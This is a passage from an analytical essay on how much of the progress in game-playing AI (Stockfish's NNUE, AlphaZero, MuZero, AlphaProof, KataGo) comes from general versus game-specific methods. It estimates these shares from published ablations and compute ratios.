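Until then, ideas had mostly moved from chess to shogi. According to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), by a developer of a leading shogi program, shogi programmers had borrowed a great deal from Stockfish for about five years and given almost nothing back. Another shogi programmer then adapted NNUE to Stockfish. Stockfish's developers tested the new evaluation against the old one in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network gained 92.8 Elo over 60,000 games and 89.5 Elo over 40,000 longer games using eight processor threads. Both sides had the same thinking time, although a program using NNUE typically examines only about half as many positions per second.

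The first networks learned to predict the score that Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation would give after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* compares the result to a search-depth multiplier, because the network immediately produces an estimate that the old program could reach only by searching further. The developers kept the handwritten rules for a time. A wiki article, *Stockfish NNUE*, describes a patch from August 2020 that used the network when material was fairly even and the faster handwritten rules otherwise, which gained about 20 more Elo.

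| Change | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| NNUE evaluation, August 2020 | 93 and 89 Elo in two tests | Same program, handwritten evaluation |
| Stockfish 12, first release with NNUE | About 130 Elo | Stockfish 11 |
| Stockfish 16.1, handwritten evaluation gone | Up to 27 Elo | Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 18, new inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 Elo | Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 19, new inputs for pairs of pawns | Up to 44 Elo | Stockfish 18 |

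The figure for version 12 comes from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, because the release notes give only a ratio of at least ten game pairs won for each one lost. Only the first row isolates the effect of the evaluation. The other rows compare whole releases, which also changed the search and other parts of the program.

Stockfish's developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in the summer of 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. The developers announced the removal in the release notes for Stockfish 16.1.

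Some chess knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. The first networks received little more than the positions of the pieces. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The network learns the value of each pair in training, whereas programmers used to write the rules that scored pawn structure.

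NNUE has spread beyond shogi and chess, mostly to related games. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) reports a gain of about 100 Elo over a handwritten evaluation in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Fairy-Stockfish, a program for chess variants, extended the network to other board sizes, other kinds of piece, and games in which captured pieces return to the board. The method suits all these games because a move changes only a few of the network's inputs and alpha-beta search needs scores for millions of closely related positions. An image classifier usually receives unrelated photographs, so it has no previous result to update. NNUE's design therefore gives little reason to expect similar savings outside this family of games.

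### Has general learning overtaken Stockfish?

Stockfish looks like a counterexample to the view, associated with the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that general methods using more computation eventually overtake specialised engineering. AlphaZero beat it in 2017, but the handwritten program kept improving. Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost, according to its release notes. Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero's design, then became Stockfish's main rival. Stockfish beat Leela in five consecutive finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship between 2023 and 2025, according to results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the 2026 final it beat Reckless, another alpha-beta program with a neural evaluation, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses.

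However, from the second of those five finals onwards, Stockfish no longer contained the handwritten evaluation. Version 14 also trained on billions of positions evaluated by its rival Leela, alongside billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. The notes for Stockfish 14 describe free use of both sets of data as essential to its progress. By Stockfish 18, the project could train on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's data. For version 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the training positions, by then hundreds of billions.

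Learned evaluation of positions therefore overtook handwritten evaluation. But Leela, a large general-purpose network trained by playing against itself, did not overtake Stockfish, which combines a small network built for fast updates with a search that volunteers had tuned for years. This refutes the claim that specialised engineering always loses. It is much weaker evidence that specialised engineering would have stayed ahead on its own, because Stockfish has used the output of Leela's more general method since version 14. The two engines also run on different hardware, Leela on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs, so equal thinking time does not mean equal compute.

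The borrowed data also complicates using Stockfish in an efficiency estimate. According to the version 14 notes, a new tool could train a good network in a couple of hours. Counting only those hours would leave out the compute that Leela and Stockfish used to produce and evaluate billions of positions. The switch from handwritten rules to NNUE has no natural training-compute gain either, since the rules had no comparable training run. The 93 Elo measures an improvement at equal playing time.

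### Go: one ablation before AlphaGo

In 2014, the strongest Go programs still played at amateur level, and researchers were training networks to predict expert players' moves. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained theirs on about 15 million positions from professional games. They added five techniques and removed them one at a time from a medium-sized network, which took about a day to train on one graphics card.

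Two of the five techniques gave the network knowledge of Go. The first marked each stone by whether its group had one, two, or three or more liberties, the empty points an opponent must fill to capture the group. The second marked points where the ko rule forbids an immediate recapture. A third technique marked the edge of the board, which would otherwise have appeared in the network's input as a border of empty points. A fourth, masked training, excluded illegal moves from the network's predictions while it learned.

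In the last technique, Clark and Storkey built the board's reflections into the network by forcing matching weights to be equal. A reflected position therefore always produced a reflected output, and the network had about one-eighth as many separate weights. They could instead have trained on all eight versions of each position, as AlphaGo Zero later did, but they estimated that their largest network would then have taken almost a month to train instead of four days.

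| Technique removed | Where the idea applies | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.77% | |
| Built-in reflections | Tasks with the same symmetry | 34.95% | −1.82 |
| Liberty counts | Go | 35.65% | −1.12 |
| Masked training | Games with illegal moves | 36.31% | −0.46 |
| Ko marks | Go | 36.55% | −0.22 |
| Edge marks | Boards and images | 36.81% | +0.04 |
| All five | | 33.45% | −3.32 |

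Removing the techniques one at a time produced losses totaling 3.58 points, slightly more than the 3.32 lost by removing all five together, so the techniques overlapped only a little. Liberty counts and ko marks account for 1.34 of the 3.58 points. The most valuable technique was also one of the easiest to use outside Go. Clark and Storkey note that it would suit image processing but did not test it there.

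The ablation measured accuracy at roughly constant compute, so these percentages are not shares of an algorithmic gain. The paper's results support only a crude conversion from accuracy to compute. A larger network with all five techniques, trained for four days on the same model of graphics card, reached 41.06%, which was 4.29 points higher with roughly four times the compute. If accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, the 3.32 points from the five techniques would be equivalent to about three times the compute. But two training runs are too few to establish that relationship, and the larger network also had a different design.

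Accuracy at predicting expert moves is also an imperfect guide to playing strength. An earlier network by other researchers fell from 34.6% to 21.8% accuracy without the previous moves as input. Clark and Storkey left those moves out because a network could score well by learning to play near the last stone without learning to assess the position. Even their medium-sized network won about 70% of its games against GNU Go, an established program, although some earlier systems had predicted expert moves more accurately.

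AlphaGo Zero later reached far greater strength without liberty counts, learning from the arrangement of stones over recent moves. This showed that a program with enough compute did not need liberty counts, but not how much compute they might have saved. Wu later reintroduced them, along with other Go features, in KataGo to reduce the compute needed for training.

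## Methods that spread: self-play, learned search and transformers

AlphaGo Zero did not need liberty counts because it learned Go by combining self-play with learned search, which is look-ahead guided by a trained network. Researchers developed both methods on board games and later tried them on arithmetic, sorting, mathematical proof and language. Game programs in turn adopted residual networks from image recognition and transformers from machine translation.

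### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. At each turn, it scored the position each legal move would lead to and chose the move with the best result for the player whose turn it was. Its weights were random at first, so its early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games.

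The network did not have to wait for the end of a game to learn something. Temporal-difference learning, the method that began in a checkers program, changes the weights after every move:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here Y_t is the network's estimate of the outcome at move t, α is a small constant, and ∇_w Y_k is the change in weights that would raise the estimate at move k. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and then, one move later, 50%. The difference is −0.1, so the update lowers the estimate for the earlier position. With λ = 0.7, the position before that gets 0.7 times the correction, and the one before that gets 0.49 times. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

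Tesauro tested the method with and without backgammon knowledge. One network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games of self-play, it played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used handcrafted features such as the strength of a blockade. Self-play had therefore made up for not having either. But adding Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network made it much stronger than any earlier program. A later version, with more training and a short look-ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

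Even in this early case, a general method and game-specific inputs each improved play. Tesauro compared playing strength, not the compute needed to reach a fixed strength, so the results give no compute ratio for either.

### Search inside the training loop

DeepMind's original AlphaGo used self-play in a more limited role. One of its networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself (Silver et al.). A second network learned to predict who won those games. During a match, a tree search combined the two networks with playouts, in which a simpler move picker quickly played the game to its end. The search made AlphaGo play better, but the networks did not learn from it.

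AlphaGo Zero, and later AlphaZero, made search part of the training loop. The search improves on the network's move choice, the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue.

In each simulation, the search goes down the tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

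*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses this form with c = 1.5. Q is the average value found so far for move a in position s, P is the probability that the network gives the move, and N counts visits. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, with 80 going to move A (P = 0.7) and 19 to move B (P = 0.3). The second term is 0.13 for A and 0.225 for B, so the search will visit B next unless A's average value is higher by more than about 0.1. A move to which the network gives too low a probability still gets some visits, and it gets many more if its results are good.

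Suppose the opponent has a strong reply to A, and the search ends with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B. The training target is then 25% for A and 75% for B, although the network had started with 70% and 30%. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, AlphaGo Zero minimised

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where z is the result of the game, v the network's prediction of it, π the search's shares of visits and p the network's move probabilities. After training on many such positions, the network will tend to prefer B at once, and the next search can spend its simulations on what happens after B.

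The loop works only while search improves on the network's own choices. Search improved on them greatly in Go, where the final AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. Earlier research had suggested that self-play training might oscillate or make a program forget what it had learned, but Silver and colleagues saw neither problem.

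They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting expert moves, but within 24 hours the self-play program was beating it. This is good evidence that self-play reaches levels of play that imitation of human games does not. It is less clear that self-play saves compute at lower levels, because the human games already existed, while the self-play program had to generate 4.9 million games over three days, with 1,600 simulations for every move.

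### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Each of DeepMind's next programs needed less information about its game.

| Program | Game knowledge removed | Game knowledge that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | | Expert games, handcrafted inputs, a move picker for playouts, symmetries, rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games, handcrafted inputs, playouts | Symmetries, rules, board layout |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries | Rules, a way to encode each game's board and moves |
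| MuZero | Use of the rules during search | Legal moves in the actual position, rewards and results |

AlphaGo Master, a program between the first two rows, used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but kept human data and handcrafted features. It was rated 4,858 and lost a match to the final AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11. Human data and handcrafted features were evidently not needed to play at that level. The match does not show whether they would have saved compute in reaching it, because AlphaGo Zero had by then trained for 40 days with a network twice as deep as in its three-day run.

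AlphaZero still needed exact rules, because its search has to know what position each imagined move leads to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict what it needs. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe its three networks:

$$h^0 = f^{\text{rep}}(S), \qquad (h^{k+1}, r^{k+1}) = f^{\text{dyn}}(h^k, a^k), \qquad (v^k, p^k) = f^{\text{pred}}(h^k)$$

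MuZero's first network turns the real position into a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and an imagined move, and predicts the next list and any reward. The third predicts the outcome and good moves from the list, as AlphaZero's network does from the board. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the second network five times, without using the game's rules. The lists need to contain only what helps to predict rewards, outcomes and moves, not a full description of the board.

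MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. The same algorithm also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero could not have run without a simulator to search in. MuZero thus widened the range of problems the method applies to, which is a different kind of progress from an algorithmic gain, because a program that already has exact rules does not need to use compute to learn them.

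### Matrix multiplication and sorting

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program from 2022, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. The mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough, and applying his method twice reduces the count for 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues used AlphaTensor to look for methods that need even fewer in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022).

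"Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning" represents matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones that records which products of input entries go into each output entry. Writing this array as a sum of R simple arrays gives a method that uses R multiplications. In the paper's game, a player starts with the full array and subtracts one simple array per move, trying to reach zero in as few moves as possible. The player loses one point per move.

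AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications. The best method previously known took 80.

Fawzi and colleagues kept AlphaZero's general approach in AlphaTensor but had to change a good deal. The game usually has more than 10¹² possible moves per turn, against a few hundred in Go, so AlphaTensor considers only a sample of them. Its network is based on a transformer adapted to three-dimensional arrays. It also learns from artificial problems, which are easy to make by adding up randomly chosen simple arrays, so the answer is known in advance. Training on these and the real problem together worked much better than training on either alone. Before each game, the program rewrites the array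 in a random equivalent form, much as AlphaGo Zero used rotated boards. Fawzi and colleagues report that the additions greatly improved on a plain AlphaZero agent. Several of these additions use knowledge of the new problem.

Mankowitz and colleagues' AlphaDev applied the approach to short sorting programs. Each move adds one processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human-made version, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the human-made version's 28. Developers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines, which were up to 70% faster for five numbers but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

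Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether learned search was the best method for the task. They compared it with a method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it, and they gave that method at least as much computing time.

| Task | Starting point of the random-change method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly three or five numbers | Nothing | AlphaDev found better programs |
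| Sort exactly three, four or five numbers | A nearly optimal program | Equal length; the random-change method used less compute |
| Sort up to three, four or five numbers | A nearly optimal program | AlphaDev found faster programs |

AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, and the other method up to 31 trillion. That difference greatly overstates any saving in compute, because AlphaDev uses a neural network to choose its instructions. In the middle row, the less general approach was more efficient because it improved a good human-written solution by trial and error, while AlphaDev learned from scratch. In the earlier notation, g for learned search was below 1 on those tasks relative to that approach.

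### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The search works like a game in which a position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training for each. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned a silver-medal score.

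A Go program always starts from the same empty board and gets varied positions from the games it plays, but a proof program has no such starting point and needs a supply of problems. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days on Google's AI hardware, more than the 80,000 used for the main training loop.

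Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. AlphaProof's curriculum came instead from a scheduling program, which prioritized new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time over those that it always or never solved.

The search and training changed as well:

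- All parts of a split statement need a proof, so at such points the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.
- AlphaZero commits to a move and searches again, but AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt because it has no opponent to answer.
- AlphaZero learns from the visit counts in every game, including the loser's positions. AlphaProof learns from the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs and discards failed attempts.
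- AlphaZero starts from random weights. AlphaProof's network had already trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or symbols) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

AlphaProof's success rate on problems it had never seen rose throughout its main training loop. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, using more compute in training reduced the compute needed later. More search during use also helped the final version, which solved 33.2% of a set of past olympiad problems with two chip-minutes per problem and 43.7% with twelve chip-hours, 360 times as much. Extra training on variants of the target problems, at 500 chip-days per problem, raised the share solved to 58.3%.

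These figures measure the whole system. Hubert and colleagues compare it with other provers, but those had different networks and training data, so the results do not isolate how much AlphaZero's loop improves on a simpler way of training the same network on the same problems.

### Tree search in language models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports an unsuccessful attempt to apply learned tree search to reasoning in ordinary language, where a model could explore several lines of argument before settling on one. The researchers had the model mark the steps of its reasoning so that the search could branch between them. A second model, trained beforehand, estimated how promising each partial answer was. The researchers then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process, as in AlphaZero.

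DeepSeek gives two reasons why this failed at scale. One is that text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Ten moves in a game with 35 choices per move give about 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The other reason is that the search relies at every step on the second model's estimates, which were hard to learn. DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle seen in Go, where the estimates improved with each round and made the next round better.

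Search still improved answers when the researchers used it with a value model trained beforehand and did not try to repeat the cycle. They warn that their result does not show that the approach can't work. DeepSeek-R1 was instead trained by reinforcement learning without a search tree. It produced a group of complete answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored better than the rest of the group.

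Later research has found some ways to make tree search useful. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks and used 5.7 times less processor time than an extended run of ordinary training. This evidence is unusually useful because it is a ratio of compute, though it covers only one small model on one kind of task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, cite the same work as an example of tree search bringing only modest gains. Both descriptions can be correct, since Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compare scores and DeepSearch's figure compares processor time.

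Zhang and colleagues propose another reason why tree search does worse in language than in games. The search chooses branches partly by visit count, favouring those it has rarely tried. In Go, different moves put stones on different points, but in language two branches may express the same argument in different words, and the search treats the second as unexplored. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that if every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, exploration in the long run takes m times the effort it would if the wordings shared one count.

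Their remedy estimates how often the model has been in a similar internal state. The program pairs each occurrence of a state with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the state. If the state has occurred once, the best prediction is the list itself, whose squared entries average 1. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of the n lists. Most of the +1s and −1s cancel, so the expected average square falls to 1/n. The size of the prediction therefore gives an approximate count, which similar states share.

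With this change in both training and use, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 4.96 percentage points for one model and 4.37 for another, compared with standard tree search. These gains support the diagnosis and show that a component that worked well in board games needed redesigning for language.

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) divides current uses of tree search with language models into search that improves an answer while the model is producing it and search that generates examples for further training. The second use is the closest descendant of AlphaZero's training loop.

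### Language models that play against themselves

Other researchers have used self-play without search. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained language models by having them play simple two-player games against themselves. Training a four-billion-parameter model only on Kuhn poker, a form of poker with a three-card deck, raised its scores by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games improved its scores less.

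This is transfer in the strict sense, since some ability the model gained by training on poker carried over to mathematics. The result does not show that self-play is the way to gain that ability with the least compute. Calculating a compute ratio would require comparing this model with one trained directly on mathematics to the same score.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, replaced the opponent in self-play with a problem-setter. One model writes small programming problems and then tries to solve them, and its answers are checked by running the code. The model gets a higher reward for setting problems that it can solve only some of the time, so it produces its own curriculum, whereas AlphaProof used a scheduler for this. This stage needed no human-written problems, though the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text.

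The table compares the parts of AlphaZero's method that each system uses.

| System | Opponent | Tree search in training | Main training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Itself | Yes | Its own games |
| AlphaTensor | None | Yes | Its own games and artificial problems |
| AlphaDev | None | Yes | Programs it built |
| AlphaProof | None | Yes | Proofs it found, plus some human proofs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | Tried and abandoned | Its own answers, scored automatically |
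| SPIRAL | Itself | No | Its own games |
| Absolute Zero | A problem-setter (the same model) | No | Its own problems and solutions |

Every system in the table learns from its own attempts and some automatic check on them. That broad idea has spread widely, although not all the credit belongs to work on games, since learning by trial and error is much older than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's exact algorithm has spread much less. None of the systems outside board games uses both an opponent and a tree search, and those that kept the search had to adapt it.

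Published efficiency gains in games usually come from specific algorithms. If a new way of allocating search halves the compute needed to train a Go program, the widespread use of reinforcement learning in language models doesn't show whether that gain carries over to them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is trained with reinforcement learning but has no search tree, so the new method would not apply to it.

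These methods have succeeded in Go, matrix multiplication, sorting and formal proof, all of which allow a computer to check the result exactly and with little computation. DeepSeek's researchers likewise found that reinforcement learning depended heavily on reliable scoring, and that their scoring methods carried over poorly to open-ended writing. A forecaster has more reason to expect these methods to transfer to programming than to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

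### Residual networks

AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo did not come only from self-play. Its network used residual blocks, which He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015 for recognising images. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and adding layers could even make them less accurate. A residual block computes

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + F(x)$$

where x is the block's input and F is a few ordinary layers. The block has to learn only a correction to what it receives. If no correction is needed, F can stay close to zero and the input passes through almost unchanged, so extra depth does less harm.

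Silver and colleagues measured how network design affected playing strength in Go. They trained four versions on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Each used either AlphaGo's older convolutional design or the residual one, and either separate networks for moves and outcomes or a single network for both. All four played with the same search and five seconds per move. The residual design added more than 600 Elo. Using a single network added about another 600, partly because it was faster but mainly, they argue, because learning both tasks together gave it a better representation of the position.

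A player with a 600 Elo lead is expected to score about 97%. Neither change contains any knowledge of Go. *Learning to Play* attributes much of the strength of such programs to the quality of the residual network. So a large part of what looked like progress in Go came from a method designed for image recognition. The experiment does not show by what factor this method reduced the training compute needed, because all four networks learned from games that a strong residual network had already generated. In self-play, a weaker network would have had to learn from its own games.

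### Transformers

Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its main operation, attention, lets every part of the input draw information directly from every other part. For part i, the network computes

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Each part has three learned lists of numbers: q represents the kind of information relevant to it, k the kind of information it contains, and v the information it passes on. The weight w_ij is large when q_i matches k_j, and q and k each contain d numbers. In a sentence, the parts are words or pieces of words, and a pronoun can use information from the noun it refers to. On a chessboard, the parts can be the 64 squares.

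The transformer design addresses a doubt that Silver and colleagues had about convolution in chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. A convolutional layer with filters three squares wide passes information only one square further, so connecting opposite corners takes seven layers. Attention connects them in one layer, but each layer has to compare all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares.

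AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was an early example of a major game system that used a transformer. The transformer suited the game because a player may command a few units or more than a hundred, and a transformer can process a list of any length. AlphaStar also used residual networks to read the map. It first learned from recordings of human games, then trained in a league against earlier versions of itself and programs trained to find its weaknesses. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players. It used no look-ahead search, so it is another system that did not combine self-play with learned search.

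Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind went further in chess in 2024. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated every legal move. The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on Lichess without looking ahead. However, Stockfish had already done the look-ahead when it evaluated about 15 billion combinations of position and move for the training data. An estimate that counted only the network's training would omit that computation, just as an estimate for Stockfish would be incomplete if it ignored the Leela data used to train it.

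Leela Chess Zero began with a residual convolutional network like AlphaZero's and later changed to transformers. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers reported that their design clearly outperformed AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation and matched Ruoss and colleagues' model with a thirtieth. They attribute much of this to how the attention mechanism represents the relations between squares. Distance along a sequence, as used for text, is a poor guide to these relations, because a bishop's important squares lie on diagonals and change whenever a piece blocks one. The general design therefore needed some adaptation to chess to give its full benefit.

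In a September 2026 study, Braun found the same need for adaptation but reached a different decision. Braun trained small chess networks on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network with plain attention was slightly worse than the convolutional one at predicting held-out data, by 0.0060 nats (a unit of prediction error). The best attention network used Smolgen, a technique from the Leela project that lets the current position influence which squares attend to each other. It was better than the convolutional network by 0.0090 nats, which means it gave the correct answers about 0.9% more probability on average.

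The attention network that gained this small advantage processed positions at 36% of the speed of a convolutional network in large batches and 46% in small ones, and its peak memory use in training was 5.17 times as high. The convolutional network in the speed test had a different output layer from the one in the accuracy test, so the speed and accuracy comparisons don't match exactly. In self-play, a network that runs at 36% of the speed produces roughly a third as many games in the same time. Braun kept convolution and added a step that periodically summarises the whole board and passes the summary to every square.

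Braun did not run the complete training loop with both designs, so the study provides no estimate of the algorithmic gain from attention. It also does not contradict Leela's results, because the gain from a method can depend on scale. Braun's final network had 6.3 million parameters, and Leela's largest are many times bigger. The study also shows how a method can improve predictions and still make training less efficient.

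Transformers are also used in the systems that applied AlphaZero's ideas outside games. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof all combine search methods developed on board games with a network architecture developed on text. Their success is partly evidence for both, and none of the three papers separates the contribution of search from that of the transformer.

The fall in the compute needed to train game programs therefore includes general progress that researchers made elsewhere. The 600 Elo that Silver and colleagues gained from residual networks would appear in a record of Go programs as progress in Go, though these networks had already improved image recognition. Because they helped in two very different fields, a forecaster has better grounds for calling that part of the gain general. But a forecaster who combined separate estimates for games and images as if they were independent would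 count the same invention twice.

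## How much of one Go program's gain was game-specific

Residual networks added 600 Elo to AlphaGo Zero, but Elo measures playing strength rather than compute. Wu's ablations of the Go program KataGo provide figures in terms of compute, and Wu also classed each major improvement as general or domain-specific.

KataGo starts from random play and learns in the same loop of self-play and search as AlphaZero. Wu estimates that it matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, with about a fiftieth of the self-play compute, so G is about 50.

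### How firm the factor of 50 is

To compare programs with networks of different sizes, Wu counted network evaluations and assumed that each takes compute proportional to bc². Here b is the number of residual blocks and c is the number of channels, the features that the network computes at each point of the board. KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels. By this formula, evaluating that network takes about 1/24 as much compute as evaluating one with 20 blocks and 256 channels.

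Wu calls the formula crude, and later measurements support that. Braun timed chess networks of equal depth on a different graphics card. Cutting the width from 128 channels to 96 should have made the network 1.78 times faster under the formula, but the measured speedup was 1.28. If the same was true of KataGo's hardware, the formula overstates the saving from starting with small networks.

The gain also depends on the level of play. In the first version of the paper, from February 2019, Wu compared a week-long run with Leela Zero, an open Go project based on AlphaZero. The table pairs networks from the two projects with ratings within about 50 Elo and gives compute in millions of evaluations by the 20-block network.

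| Likely level on good hardware | Leela Zero | KataGo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 46,000 | 562 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85,000 | 2,466 | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 157,000 | 30,000 | 5 |

The ratio falls from 82 to 5 as the programs get stronger. The fiftyfold figure doesn't contradict the table, because it comes from a later run and a different opponent, but it too applies to one level of play and one opponent.

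### What Wu changed

Several of KataGo's improvements address a data shortage: the network has far less to learn from when it predicts who will win than when it predicts moves. Each self-play game gives it a training example for move prediction at every fully searched turn, but only one result. A game on the full 19 × 19 board often exceeds 250 moves, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026).

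Playout cap randomization gets more results from the same compute. (A playout here is one simulation in the tree search. KataGo does not play it out to the end of the game.) In the early settings of the 2019 version, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and only 100 on the others. The average is

$$0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 100 = 225$$

simulations per move. With the same compute, KataGo therefore finishes about 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 simulations on every move. Only the fully searched moves become training examples, so it gets about two thirds as many of those. Simply searching less on every move would not have the same effect, because a short search rarely departs from the network's first choice and so teaches it little about moves.

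Forced playouts improve exploration. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that self-play sometimes tries unexpected moves, but a good move can look bad until the search has followed it for several turns. KataGo guarantees each move it tries a minimum number of simulations:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2PN}$$

P is the move's probability after noise is added, and N is the number of simulations so far. With P = 0.05 and N = 600, the minimum is about 8 simulations. Most such moves turn out to be bad, and KataGo should not learn to play them. So it prunes the training target by subtracting forced simulations that the search would not have chosen given its final estimates.

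Global pooling, which Braun later added to a chess network, summarizes the whole board in KataGo using the average and maximum of some channels. It helps with ko, where a player who isn't allowed to recapture immediately first makes a threat elsewhere, perhaps on the far side of the board. Image-recognition researchers had developed a similar mechanism called Squeeze-and-Excitation.

The auxiliary policy target trains the network to predict the opponent's next reply as well as its own move. KataGo uses this prediction only in training, where the extra task improves what the network learns. The idea came from Darkforest, an earlier Go program from Facebook, but it would work in any setting where one action follows another.

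Wu classed those four methods as general and the remaining two as domain-specific. With ownership and score targets, the network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. Suppose KataGo loses because it rated a group of stones as safe and the opponent captured them. The result alone shows only that something went wrong, while the ownership target shows which stones KataGo misjudged.

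The last component gives the network facts about Go that it would otherwise have to work out. The inputs include the liberty counts that Clark and Storkey had tested. They also mark stones that cannot escape capture and groups that the opponent could never capture, even with unlimited consecutive moves. Wu also added passing rules that end a game once every region of the board is settled.

### From ablation factors to shares

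Each ablation run lasted about two days. The factors below give how many times as much training KataGo needed without a component to reach the same rating. Because gains multiply, the natural way to divide up the total is by logarithms:

$$\text{log share of } i = \frac{\log g_i}{\log G}$$

A component that contributes a factor of 3 to a ninefold total gain has a log share of one half, because 3 × 3 = 9.

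| Component | Wu's label | Factor | Log share of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | General | 1.37 | 14% |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | General | 1.25 | 10% |
| Global pooling | General | 1.60 | 21% |
| Auxiliary policy target | General | 1.30 | 12% |
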